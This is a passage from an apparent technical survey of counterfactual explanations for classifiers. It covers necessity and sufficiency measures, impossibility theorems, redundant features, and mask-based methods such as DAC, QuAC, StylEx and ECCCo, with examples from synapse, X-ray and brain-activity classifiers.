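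$$\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha=\tfrac12 \quad\text{(both needed)},\qquad \int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha=\tfrac12 \quad\text{(either enough)}$$

and brightness gets the other half. Integrated gradients therefore show that both classifiers use both features, which removing one feature at a time can miss, but they don't show that the two classifiers combine the features differently.

### The informative images never occur

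Editing one feature alone produces mixed images, such as a plus shape with the brightness of a minus, which the data never contain. A strict plausibility rule, meaning one that sets any minimum density, forbids these images.

The four classifiers agree on every image that occurs, so an explainer that only queries f on such images has to give all four the same explanation. If that explanation names both features, it is wrong for the shape-only and the brightness-only classifiers. A better search method, a better generator or a larger dataset would not help. The explainer needs either inputs from outside the data or access to f's internals, such as its gradients.

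How f classifies mixed images matters only if the data change. As long as mixed images never occur, the four classifiers are interchangeable. But if a hospital buys a scanner that makes every image brighter, the brightness-only classifier will classify healthy patients as diseased, while the shape-only classifier will work as before. Warning of such failures is one of the main reasons to explain a classifier.

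A more serious worry is that f's training data contained no mixed images. Its output on a mixed image is therefore an extrapolation, and may change because the image is unusual rather than because of the edited feature. The table above assumes clean edits and a classifier that depends only on shape and brightness, so a single flip on a real image is weaker evidence than it would be under those assumptions.

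In most real data the features are not perfectly redundant. In the 90% example, each kind of mixed image is common enough to pass a moderate density threshold. If brightness matched the class in 99.9% of images, each kind would be one image in 2,000. The choice of threshold would then determine whether the explanation can separate the two features, and the person setting it may not notice.

### Necessity and sufficiency

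To test whether a feature's value was necessary for f's output, one can change it and hold the other features fixed. To test whether it was sufficient, one can hold it fixed and change the others. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) expresses both necessity and sufficiency as probabilities.

They start from a philosophical distinction between but-for causes and actual causes. A feature's value is a *but-for cause* of the output if changing it alone would change the output. It is an *actual cause* if changing it would change the output under some setting of the other features. In a plus image, plus brightness is not a but-for cause of the either-enough classifier's output, because the plus shape is enough to produce that output. It is still an actual cause, because changing it would change the output if the shape were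 minus.

For a feature $x_j$ with current value a, and an original output y\*, Mothilal and colleagues define

$$\alpha=\Pr\big((x_j\leftarrow a'\Rightarrow y\neq y^*)\mid x_j=a,\;y=y^*\big),\qquad \beta=\Pr\big(y=y^*\mid x_j\leftarrow a\big)$$

$x_j\leftarrow a$ means setting the feature $x_j$ directly to the value a. Necessity, α, is how often the output changes when $x_j$ takes a new value a′ and the other features stay fixed. Sufficiency, β, is how often the output stays the same when $x_j$ is fixed and the other features vary.

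In their example, a model outputs 1 when $0.45x_1+0.1x_2$ is at least 0.5, with both features between 0 and 1. The input (1, 1) scores 0.55. Methods that score features by their contribution to the output give $x_1$ a higher score because its coefficient is larger. But a counterfactual can change either feature alone, since lowering $x_1$ to 0.88 or $x_2$ to 0.49 is enough to change the output.

If the new values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, changing $x_1$ alone flips the output 89% of the time, and changing $x_2$ alone flips it 50% of the time. These rates are the two features' necessities. The sufficiency of $x_1$ is 50% and that of $x_2$ is 11%. With only two features, the sufficiency of one is always 100% minus the necessity of the other, because holding $x_1$ fixed and varying $x_2$ measures both the sufficiency of $x_1$ and the necessity of $x_2$. The model is a graded version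 of "both needed", in which $x_1$ is largely necessary, $x_2$ is partly necessary, and neither guarantees the result.

Mothilal and colleagues then tested whether the features ranked highest by two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, are necessary or sufficient. LIME fits a simple linear model around the input, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. For 200 test inputs from each of three datasets on income and credit, they searched for counterfactuals while changing only one of the three top-ranked features. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, this search found counterfactuals less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Changing only the features outside the top three almost always produced a counterfactual.

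They also held a top feature fixed and let the search change all the other features. On the German data and on US census data, the search still succeeded in nearly all cases, so these features were not sufficient either.

The third dataset, from LendingClub, has one dominant feature, a loan grade that the company computes from several factors, including the applicant's credit score. LIME ranked the grade first for 98% of applicants. Changing the grade alone was nearly always enough to find one counterfactual, but its sufficiency stayed below 20% with DiCE, which looks for several different counterfactuals at once.

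These results suggest that f's decision can often flip without a change to its most important feature, but they probably exaggerate how often. On the German data, they compare one feature with 17 others. The definitions also assume that any feature can change independently of the others, as Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the successful counterfactuals may describe applicants who could not exist.

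Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, criticise this assumption and make the choice of inputs an explicit part of the definition. They call it the *context*, a probability distribution D over inputs z. For a condition c, such as "brightness is plus", and an output y, they define

$$PS(c,y)=P\big(f(z)=y\mid c(z)=1\big),\qquad PN(c,y)=P\big(c(z)=1\mid f(z)=y\big)$$

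The probability of sufficiency (PS) is how often f outputs y when the condition holds. The probability of necessity (PN) is how often the condition holds when f outputs y. Watson and colleagues compare PS to the precision, and PN to the recall, of a rule that predicts f's output from the condition.

The two-feature example shows how much these scores depend on the context. The table gives the scores of "brightness is plus" for the output plus, first with images as they occur in the data, then with all four combinations of shape and brightness equally likely.

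| Classifier | PS, data as they occur | PN, data as they occur | PS, all combinations | PN, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Brightness only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both needed | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Either enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

When the scores are computed on the data as they occur, brightness appears perfectly necessary and perfectly sufficient, even for the classifier that ignores it. When they are computed on all feature combinations, its scores for that classifier fall to one half, which is chance level, and each classifier has a different pair of scores. The definitions allow either context, so readers can't tell whether a score describes f or the data unless the context is named.

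### Limits that hold for every explainer

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) listed nine properties that one might want from a counterfactual explainer and proved that seven combinations of these properties are impossible to satisfy. Their proofs cover classifiers with finitely many features and values, and allow any combination of feature values as an input, even one that doesn't occur in the data.

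Redundant features can make it impossible for an explainer to meet three requirements together: it must always return an explanation (Success), the explanation must not be empty (Non-Triviality), and it may contain only feature values shared by all inputs in the class (Coreness). The either-enough classifier outputs plus for a plus shape with minus brightness and also for a minus shape with plus brightness, so no single value is common to all its plus inputs. The question "what must an image have for f to call it plus?" therefore has no answer that meets all three requirements. For the both-needed classifier, the question has such an answer for plus but not for minus.

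A second impossibility is that, when features can have more than two values, an explainer cannot always find a set of features such that changing all of them, and no others, always alters the decision. Amgoud and Cooper use a toy classifier that picks an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. It chooses the cinema when it is freezing and the friend likes reading. If the friend liked skiing instead, it would choose the mountain, but if she liked climbing, it would still choose the cinema. Changing the temperature, or both features, also alters the decision for some new values but not others. An explanation that names a feature without its new value can therefore wrongly imply that any change to that feature would alter the decision.

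They also show that nearly all existing explainers return one type of counterfactual, the *credulous sufficient reason*. This is the set of differences between the input and some other input that f classifies differently. The set can include features f doesn't use, so for the shape-only classifier, the difference between a plus image and a minus image includes brightness. Many explainers in this family also pick the smallest difference, which would exclude brightness, but only if they may query f on a mixed image. A strict plausibility rule forbids that query.

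Another line of work lists all minimal sets of features instead of naming just one. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) builds on two kinds of set. An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee f's output, whatever values the other features take. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to change f's output while the other features keep theirs. Every set of one kind shares at least one feature with every set of the other kind, and the full list of either kind determines the full list of the other.

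This relation explains the swap between the last two classifiers in the table of edits. For a plus image, the either-enough classifier has two abductive explanations, shape alone and brightness alone. Any contrastive explanation must overlap with both, so it must contain both features. The both-needed classifier has a single abductive explanation containing both features, so each feature alone is a contrastive explanation.

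Even complete lists of the explanations for one input can leave out a feature that f uses. Ignatiev and colleagues consider a classifier that outputs 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, or if $x_3$ is 1. For the input (1, 0, 0), it outputs 0. The only abductive explanation is $\{x_2, x_3\}$, and the contrastive explanations are $\{x_2\}$ and $\{x_3\}$, so $x_1$ appears in none of them.

They propose a third kind of explanation that can recover such a feature. It pairs a change with a *support*, the features that must stay as they are for the change to work. In this example, one such explanation is "set $x_2$ to 1 and keep $x_1$ at 1", which guarantees the output 1 whatever $x_3$ is. An ordinary counterfactual would include only $x_2$, whereas this explanation also includes $x_1$. In their tests on tree ensembles and neural networks, computing these explanations was fast enough to be practical.

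### How much credit a redundant feature deserves

So far, the aim has been to find out which feature f uses. Some researchers think an explanation should not depend on this when two features carry the same information. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI), a family of scores for how stable an explanation is under small changes to the input, the model or the data. One score concerns redundancy, and its motivating example is a dataset that records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Recording it twice should not affect how important temperature looks.

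To test this, they generate a feature $x_j$ from another feature $x_i$ and independent noise Z:

$$x_j=\alpha x_i+\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,Z$$

As α approaches 1, the two features become identical. Sengupta and colleagues merge them into one and compare the explanations from before and after the merge. The reliability score is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average difference between the two explanations. They write that as features become perfectly redundant, "their attributions should converge".

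For the shape-only classifier, making the two features' credits converge conflicts with faithfulness. A faithful explanation gives all the credit to shape and none to brightness, however strongly the two correlate, so an explanation with converging credits describes a different classifier. The formula is somewhat more lenient than the sentence because it deletes one feature and checks the remaining feature's credit. A faithful explanation could pass if the test deletes brightness. If the test deletes shape, brightness has zero credit, but the merged feature, which now carries all the information, should get a large share.

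Integrated gradients and SHAP did badly on the redundancy test. Across datasets of brain recordings, motion sensor readings and electricity use, Δ was between 0.97 and 1.00 for integrated gradients and between 0.76 and 0.98 for SHAP, so most of their scores were only slightly above one half. When Sengupta and colleagues duplicated a sensor channel, integrated gradients gave an attribution of 0.42 to the original and 0.40 to the copy. They count this as a failure to merge the two, but a network trained with both channels may well have put weight on both, in which case the split describes the network correctly.

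Sengupta and colleagues state that ERI is meant to complement faithfulness, not replace it. Their results show that it couldn't replace faithfulness, because a method that returns the same explanation for every input gets a perfect stability score but is useless for selecting features that predict the outcome.

Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, give another reason against splitting credit equally. They describe a video on an online platform and an unauthorised copy of it, and argue that the original deserves all the credit even though the contents always match. Likewise, a television presenter who reads out a weather model's forecast deserves no credit for its accuracy.

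Their measure redraws one independent factor at random while holding the others fixed, and records how much the outcome varies. When one variable causes another, redrawing the cause also updates the effect. The copy has no variation of its own, so it gets zero credit.

If f reads only the copy, an explanation faithful to f credits the copy, ERI's principle treats both videos alike, and Gao and Zhao credit the original. Gao and Zhao's answer is correct about what happens if someone changes the original, because the copy then changes too, and so does f's output. But it would mislead an engineer who wants to know which file to replace to change f's output. In the scan example, the disease causes both the bright patch and the swelling. If the causal diagram includes the disease, and the disease fully determines both signs, Gao and Zhao's measure would give all the credit to the disease and none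 to either sign.

Equal treatment makes sense for Celsius and Fahrenheit because they record the same quantity and can differ only through a recording error. Shape and brightness are separate properties that happen to coincide in the training data. They may no longer coincide in images from a new scanner, and then it matters which one f uses.

### Which of several features a network learns

Training is more likely to produce some of the four classifiers than others, as the experiments on shortcut cues suggested. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, examined such preferences inside the network. They generated 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. From these they selected training sets in which two features matched the label perfectly and the third was unrelated to it, and used them to train two standard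 image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50.

Hermann and Lampinen tested what a network had learned by freezing it and training a linear model to predict each feature from the activity in its upper layers. When colour and shape both predicted the label, the linear model could recover colour almost perfectly from AlexNet but shape much less well. When shape and texture both predicted the label, it recovered shape better than texture. The results for ResNet-50 followed the same pattern. In AlexNet, the less recoverable feature was sometimes harder to recover than before training, so training had suppressed a feature that was useful for predicting the label.

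The order matched how easily the linear model could decode the same features from the networks before training, which suggests that a network builds on features that its random starting weights already make easy to extract. In another experiment, using lists of zeros and ones, Hermann and Lampinen paired a feature that a single layer can extract with one that needs several layers. The easy feature sometimes suppressed the hard one even though the hard one predicted the label better.

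These experiments don't directly show which features the output depends on. A linear model may recover a feature that later layers ignore, and the output may depend on a feature that is hard to recover. The order also doesn't hold for all data. Earlier work that Hermann and Lampinen cite found that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, classify by texture rather than shape.

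### Equally accurate models that use different features

Training with a different architecture, data or random seed may produce an equally accurate model that uses a different feature. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) bases a theorem about feature rankings on this possibility. It assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, one good model gives more weight to the first and another gives more weight to the second. It calls this the Rashomon property, after the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the data equally well.

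No feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete across these models. A faithful ranking places one feature above another exactly when the model gives it more weight, a stable ranking stays the same across the models, and a complete ranking orders every pair of features. A faithful ranking puts shape first for the shape-only classifier and brightness first for the brightness-only classifier, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. One solution is to give up completeness. A method called Dash does this by averaging the credit over many good models, so that interchangeable features end up tied.

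The theorem is less worrying if the goal is to explain one particular f, because stability in this sense is then the wrong criterion. If two models use different features, faithful explanations of them should differ. An explanation averaged over many models describes the data rather than f.

The same choice arises with counterfactuals. Suppose the bank whose model uses only income could switch to an equally accurate model that uses only savings and accepts anyone with at least £4,500. An applicant who follows the faithful counterfactual and raises only their income gets the loan today, but will be refused if the bank switches models and their savings are still £3,000. The plausible counterfactual raises both income and savings, so it works for both models. It misdescribes the current model, but it is safer advice for someone who will reapply next year.

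## Removing changes the classifier does not respond to

The loan applicant's plausible counterfactual raised both income and savings. If we query the bank's model once more with the higher income but the original savings of £3,000, it still accepts the applicant, so the explanation can leave out the change in savings.

Several image methods let a generator change whatever differs between the classes, then undo parts of the change to find out which parts the classifier f responds to. Each test uses a hybrid input, which takes some features from the original and the rest from its counterfactual. In principle, this works even when the classifier is imperfect and the classes differ in several features.

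### Building and scoring a hybrid image

*Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method of this kind, called DAC. It starts with a cycle-GAN, a pair of generators that translate images from one class to another and back. The cycle-GAN is trained on labelled images, without using f. It turns a real image $x_R$ of class i into a counterfactual $x_C$ of class j. DAC keeps the pair only if f gives $x_C$ a probability of at least 0.8 of being in class j.

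The next step divides the change in f's output among the pixels. One option is integrated gradients with the real image and its counterfactual as the two ends of the path, so that no black image is needed. Pixel k then gets the credit

$$a_k=(x_C-x_R)_k\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_j\big(x_R+\alpha(x_C-x_R)\big)}{\partial x_k}\,d\alpha$$

where $f_j$ is the probability that f gives to class j. The credit is the change in the pixel times f's average gradient along the path. It is zero if the generator left the pixel alone or if f ignores it.

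A threshold turns the credits into a mask m, which is 1 for pixels with enough credit and 0 elsewhere. The hybrid takes the masked pixels from the real image and all others from the counterfactual:

$$x_H=m\cdot x_R+(1-m)\cdot x_C$$

To reduce artefacts, DAC closes small gaps in the mask and blurs its edges. It then runs f on the hybrid and computes the mask score

$$\Delta f(m)=f_i(x_H)-f_i(x_C)$$

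which measures how far the probability of the original class recovers when the masked pixels return. Lowering the threshold enlarges the mask, so a series of thresholds gives a curve of mask score against mask size. The DAC score is the area under this curve,

$$\text{DAC}=\int_0^1\Delta f\;d|m|$$

where |m| is the share of the image that the mask covers. A score near 1 means that a tiny mask restores almost the whole output.

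To explain a single image, DAC picks the mask with the lowest value of |m| − Δf(m). Suppose a mask covering 10% of the image has a mask score of 0.9, and one covering 30% has a score of 1. Their values are −0.8 and −0.7, so DAC picks the smaller mask. The rule can therefore drop a change that f responds to if the change covers a large area and has a weak effect.

Eckstein and colleagues tested DAC on handwritten digits, electron microscope images of fruit-fly synapses, and two artificial datasets, Disc-A and Disc-B. In Disc-A, the class depends on whether the number of triangles is odd or even. In Disc-B, each image contains two of three kinds of shape, and the class is the missing kind. The table compares the DAC scores of four ways to rank pixels. The first two columns give the best result among several attribution methods.

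| Dataset | Attribution with the counterfactual | Attribution from the real image alone | Plain difference between the images | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Synapses | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Disc-A | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Disc-B | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

The counterfactual helps most when the evidence for a class is the absence of a feature, because a single image then contains nothing to highlight. On Disc-B, ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.48, no better than chance, while the version that used the counterfactual scored 0.91.

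The benefit of using f to rank the pixels is less clear. The plain difference ranks them by how much the generator changed them, regardless of f, and it does about as well on the digits and nearly as well on the artificial images, probably because the generator changes little there that f does not need. Attribution makes a large difference only on the synapses. Disc-A and Disc-B have no redundant feature that f could ignore, so the high scores on them do not show that DAC would drop one.

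### The successor method, QuAC

DAC needs a separate cycle-GAN for each pair of classes, or 15 for the six classes in the synapse data. QuAC (Quantitative Attributions with Counterfactuals; Adjavon, Eckstein and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a StarGAN, a single generator that handles many classes.

The Funke Lab, which developed both methods, also reversed the direction of the pasting. Its account, *What's in a QuAC?*, describes cutting a region out of the generated image and adding it to the real one. QuAC tries 100 thresholds for each attribution method and keeps the smallest mask with the greatest effect on f's output. A poor attribution method therefore matters less than it would for a heatmap, because running f on the hybrid shows whether the chosen region has any effect, though a bad ranking will make the mask larger than necessary.

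The masks are necessary because the generator makes changes unrelated to the class. In an example from the Funke Lab's *So you've decided to use QuAC…*, the generator altered a cell's membrane unnecessarily. QuAC keeps only the changes inside the mask, so the final counterfactual has the original membrane.

The Funke Lab's *QuAC* lists two test datasets, one of which is synthetic and imitates cells with different levels of protein clumping (aggregation), so the differences between the classes are known in advance. The group reports that QuAC recovered the known features in its benchmarks. This is a useful check on the whole procedure, but if clumping is the only difference between the classes, any accurate classifier has to use it. To show whether QuAC drops unused features, the test would also need a second, redundant difference and a classifier known to ignore it.

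### Explaining a classifier of fruit-fly synapses

The other dataset consists of synapses, the contacts through which nerve cells pass signals by releasing chemicals called neurotransmitters. People can't reliably tell from an electron microscope image which neurotransmitter a fly synapse releases. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained a network to do so for six neurotransmitters. They tested it on 40,104 synapses from 185 neurons not used in training. Its average accuracy was 87% for single synapses, and 94% for whole neurons when the predictions for each neuron's synapses were combined by vote.

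To find out how, they applied DAC to this network and inspected the highlighted regions by eye. They found at least one visible difference for every pair of neurotransmitters, counting only differences that appeared when translating in both directions. For example, translating a GABA synapse into an acetylcholine synapse brightened the cleft (the gap between the two cells), and the reverse translation darkened it.

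They then measured three of these features by hand in 222 real images, without knowing which neurotransmitter the network had predicted. Acetylcholine synapses did have brighter clefts than GABA and glutamate synapses. Vesicles, the small sacs that hold the neurotransmitter, were larger in glutamate synapses than in GABA synapses. T-bars, a structure at the release site, were darker in glutamate synapses than in acetylcholine synapses.

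These measurements confirm that the generator found real differences between the classes, but not that f uses them. Only the hybrids provide evidence that it does, and each hybrid tests a region, while "brighter cleft" is a person's description of what changed there. *Signal or noise?*, a study of classifiers for heart recordings, describes a similar problem with heatmaps, where a highlighted T-wave could refer to the wave's height, its shape or the timing of an interval. Comparing the real and generated images narrows the possibilities, but several things may still change within one mask.

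### What happens when the classifier is wrong

In the 90% example, where f uses only brightness, a generator trained on true labels changes the shape in every counterfactual. Restoring the shape in the hybrids does not change f's output, so the mask contains only brightness, even though f is wrong about one image in ten. The other steps in the procedure don't rely on f being right either.

The Funke Lab has also used QuAC to investigate a real mistake. Kenyon cells, which are involved in the fly's sense of smell, release acetylcholine, but the network classified most of their synapses as releasing dopamine. The group translated these synapses from dopamine to acetylcholine and annotated the changes in 100 of the highest-scoring explanations. Three of the common changes also separate the two neurotransmitters in synapses that the network classifies correctly. The group concludes that Kenyon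 cell synapses seem to look more like the dopamine synapses in the training data than like the acetylcholine ones.

That hypothesis is reasonable, but the overlap is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because the generator had learned how dopamine and acetylcholine synapses differ and would tend to make those same changes whatever had caused the mistake. Eckstein and colleagues mention that the density of synapses from other neurons could also cause wrong dopamine predictions in this part of the brain. The group proposes a better test of its own hypothesis, which is to count the receiving cells for Kenyon cells and for the training data. A longer cleft goes with more receiving cells, and the existing wiring map of the fly brain makes it possible to count them.

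The Kenyon cells also illustrate a general limit of masks, which can remove changes but cannot add any. Suppose a scan classifier tends to label scans as diseased when they carry a scanner's mark that is equally common on healthy and diseased scans. The mark causes some of the classifier's errors. But a generator that has learned only the differences between healthy and diseased scans has not learned to change the mark, so no mask can reveal that the classifier uses it.

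In their 2021 paper on DAC, Eckstein and colleagues describe further limits of the method. GANs may reproduce only some of the ways a class can look, so the method may miss features that appear in the others. Discarding failed translations may bias the sample, and it leaves some images without an explanation. The classes must also look fairly similar, since a cycle-GAN is unlikely to turn a mouse into a tree in a useful way.

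### The smallest mask can hide a used feature

In the two-feature example, suppose the real image is plus, the generator has changed both shape and brightness to minus, and a mask can select either feature separately. For each direction of pasting, the table shows the smallest mask that flips f.

| Classifier | Generated parts into the real image (QuAC) | Real parts into the generated image (DAC) |
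|---|---|---|
| Shape only | shape | shape |
| Brightness only | brightness | brightness |
| Both needed | shape or brightness | both |
| Either enough | both | shape or brightness |

For the first two classifiers, both methods drop the unused feature, which the plain counterfactual could not do.

For the both-needed classifier, QuAC keeps one of the two features the classifier uses and hides the other. Changing the shape alone turns the answer to minus, as in the earlier table of single-feature edits, so the smallest mask leaves out brightness. A reader who sees only this mask can't distinguish the both-needed classifier from the shape-only one. For the either-enough classifier, QuAC must keep both features, because f still outputs plus if either is left unchanged.

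DAC has the opposite weakness. It looks for parts of the real image that are sufficient to restore the original class, and a single feature is sufficient for the either-enough classifier, so DAC can miss the other. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns of a related problem in research on neural network internals, where counterfactual tests can miss causes entirely if several are each sufficient for the same effect.

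Thresholding makes the outcome somewhat less predictable. For both of the classifiers that use two features, integrated gradients gives shape and brightness exactly half the credit each. In this idealised case, no threshold can separate them, so both stay in the mask even where one would be enough. In a real network, the credits are unlikely to be exactly equal, so a threshold can keep just one feature.

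*Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (White, Ngan and colleagues, 2021) presents CLEAR Image, a method that divides an X-ray into segments and replaces every combination of up to four segments with the corresponding parts of a generated healthy X-ray. It lists every combination that changes the diagnosis to healthy only when all its segments are replaced, rather than relying on one smallest mask. For the both-needed classifier, such a list would contain shape and brightness as separate entries.

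CLEAR Image also looks for single segments that, when restored to the healthy version, are enough to make f classify it as diseased. It estimates this from a logistic regression fitted to f's outputs on many hybrids. In one X-ray, the healthy version has log odds of −4.9. Restoring segment 9 adds 11.7, which gives 6.8, above the 4.6 that corresponds to a 99% probability of disease. Segment 11 is also enough by itself. White and colleagues found at least two such segments in 17% of their X-rays, so cases like the either-enough classifier do occur in practice.

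The X-rays also show that the raw difference between two images is an unreliable guide to what affects f. In one case, the difference contained four segments, but replacing the two nearest the top had no relevant effect on f. White and colleagues add that segments critical to f's decision are often missing from the difference.

CLEAR Image cannot show that a classifier responds to something outside the lungs in an X-ray, because it pastes only the generated lungs into the original image. This step was added because the generator tended to change irrelevant parts of the picture. CLEAR Image presents the resulting focus on the relevant area as an advantage, and notes that other methods sometimes highlight areas known to be irrelevant. But if f responds to a hospital's label in the corner, the correct explanation would highlight that label.

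### What an unnatural hybrid can prove

Like the mixed images discussed earlier, a hybrid may be so unusual that this alone changes f's output. Pasting can also leave visible edges.

Part of the inference holds despite this objection. In QuAC, the hybrid and the real image differ only inside the mask, so if f's outputs for them differ, f must respond to something there, however strange the hybrid looks. The definition of a used feature does not require natural inputs.

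The objection does weaken the next step, which is to say what f responds to. A viewer may see a brighter cleft while f reacts to the edge of the pasted region or to a faint texture. The random masks in the DAC experiments are a partial check, because they also involve pasting. They scored between 0.41 and 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected if the output recovered in proportion to the pasted area. Pasting alone therefore doesn't explain scores of 0.8 or 0.9. A stricter check would use the same mask but paste in a region from an altered image in which the cleft has not changed. If f's output still flipped, something other than the cleft would be the reason.

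A change to the intended class is also more informative when there are more classes. With only two, any disturbance strong enough to change f's prediction produces the intended class, whereas with six neurotransmitters, a damaged image could end up in any of five other classes.

Hybrids are at least less strange than the images in older tests, which covered parts of a picture with black or grey patches. White and colleagues note that black pixels can put the whole image outside f's training distribution, while blurring may change a segment too little and so understate its importance. A counterfactual provides a realistic replacement that fits its surroundings.

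### Training the generator with the classifier

Masks cannot add a missing feature, so some methods change the generator instead. *GANMEX* (2020) substitutes the classifier f for the part of a StarGAN that normally classifies images, and uses the resulting counterfactual as the baseline for attribution.

*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduces StylEx, which trains a StyleGAN2, another type of generator, together with f. An encoder compresses each image into a code, and the generator rebuilds the image from this code and f's output. The training penalises any difference between f's output on the rebuilt image and on the original, which discourages the generator from leaving out details that f responds to. The stated goal is to explain what the classifier has learned, not the true label.

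StyleGAN2 has thousands of internal "style" coordinates, many of which control a single visible attribute, such as the size of a cat's pupils. The search procedure AttFind moves each coordinate up and down on a set of images and measures the average effect on f. It picks the coordinate with the largest effect, removes the images for which this coordinate is enough, and repeats the search on the rest.

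The table shows how often changing up to ten of the selected attributes flipped f's decision, for generators trained with and without f. Each rate is based on 1,000 images.

| Classifier | Generator trained with f | Generator trained without f |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% |
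| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0% |

Including f made almost no difference for faces but was essential for the retinal images, where the signs of disease are subtle. Without f, the generator produced only healthy-looking retinas, so no mask or ranking could have recovered the disease from those images. The figures for cats and dogs are low for a different reason. The two animals differ in so many ways that it took 40 attributes to flip the classification of 94% of the images.

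Because its generator redraws the whole image, StylEx also avoids the pasted edges that masks leave, and it can change an attribute that does not occupy its own region. The second advantage matters for the two-feature images, where shape and brightness belong to the same object and a mask of pixels could hardly separate them. However, StylEx may not separate them either, because the two features always change together in its generator's training images, so a single coordinate may control both.

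Even with a separate coordinate for each feature, AttFind would miss some of the features the classifier uses. For the both-needed classifier, changing the shape flips every plus image, so AttFind removes them all and never selects brightness. For the either-enough classifier, changing one coordinate alone has no effect on how a plus image is classified, so a search that tests one coordinate at a time has no basis for selecting either. The smallest mask does better in this case because it can include both features at once. The outputs of real classifiers rarely change this abruptly, and even a small loss of confidence after the first change would give AttFind a basis for selecting a coordinate.

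### Thresholding by size instead of effect

Matsui, Taki and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanation of Brain Activity Classifiers Using Image-To-Image Transfer*, also trained a generator with f, but used a simpler method to choose which changes to keep. Their classifier uses a map of brain activity to identify which of seven tasks the person was doing, with about 92% accuracy. They subtracted the original map from its counterfactual, set the lowest values in the difference to zero, and added the remainder back to the original. This ranks changes by their size on the map, regardless of how f responds to them. The plain difference in the DAC experiments ranks changes similarly, and it did clearly worse than attribution on synapses.

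For 478 correctly classified maps, the target was a randomly chosen wrong task. The full change produced the target label in 476 cases. Removing the lowest 40% of its values cut the success rate to 68%, and removing the lowest 80% cut it to 2%. For 40 misclassified maps, the target was the correct task, and the top 20% of values still produced the target label in 24 cases. Matsui and colleagues conclude that small changes can correct the classifier's mistakes. The two groups are hard to compare, though, because a misclassified map is probably closer to its correct class than a typical map is to a random wrong one.

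As a control, they added the average difference between the two tasks instead of the counterfactual change. This produced the target label for only 4 of the 478 correctly classified maps and 2 of the 40 misclassified ones. The average difference is therefore a poor guide to what would change f's classification of a particular map.

f misclassified one map from an emotion task as a social task. The counterfactual that corrected the error added activity at the back of the brain, in an area that handles basic visual information. The emotion task had used pictures, so f had probably learned to detect pictures rather than emotional processing. This finding is valuable to an auditor, and an explanation limited to the brain areas involved in emotion would have missed it.

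Matsui and colleagues also applied the generator to its own output up to eight times, to exaggerate what f responds to. In some maps, this brought out a fine texture unlike any real brain activity. They extracted 12 such patterns and added them to real maps, where they were barely visible. On average, f then assigned 55% of the maps to the pattern's class, compared with a chance level of 14%. Matsui and colleagues suspect that the textures exploit the same weakness as adversarial examples. A mask would not reliably remove them, because f does respond to them.

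## Building counterfactuals from what the classifier has learned

Masks remove changes that don't affect f's output, but a generator still determines which changes are available. Other methods take the content of the counterfactual from f itself, using its output scores, the features in its last layer, or the parts of real images that determine its prediction.

### Treating the classifier as a generator

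Altmeyer and colleagues doubted that REVISE's believable seven was the more faithful one, and proposed a method called ECCCo (Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals). The method is based on two definitions. A counterfactual is plausible if it could have come from $p(x\mid y')$, the true distribution of inputs in the target class. It is faithful if it could have come from $p_\theta(x\mid y')$, the distribution that f, with parameters θ, has learned for that class.

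An ordinary classifier does not generate inputs, but its logits define such a distribution. Logits are the raw scores, one per class, that f converts into probabilities. ECCCo uses the negative logit of the target class as an energy, and inputs with lower energy have a higher density:

$$E_\theta(x\mid y')=-\text{logit}_{y'}(x),\qquad p_\theta(x\mid y')\propto e^{-E_\theta(x\mid y')}$$

To draw a sample, one starts from random noise and repeatedly moves the input a small step towards lower energy, adding fresh noise $r_j$ each time:

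$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2}\,\nabla_x E_\theta(x_j\mid y')+\epsilon_j r_j$$

If f has learned what a seven looks like, the samples look like sevens. Otherwise, they are just patterns that f scores highly as "seven". A counterfactual's *unfaithfulness* is its average distance from these samples, and its *implausibility* is its average distance from real examples of the target class.

The search itself does not need samples. It minimises

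$$L_{\text{clf}}(f(x'),y')+\lambda_1 d(x,x')+\lambda_2 E_\theta(x'\mid y')+\lambda_3\,\Omega(x')$$

The first two terms are the classification loss and distance used by Wachter and colleagues, the third lowers the energy, and the fourth penalizes uncertainty. The fourth term comes from conformal prediction, which uses held-out labelled examples to work out which labels are reasonable for an input, and it grows when several labels are reasonable. A variant called ECCCo+ searches only along the main directions in which the data vary.

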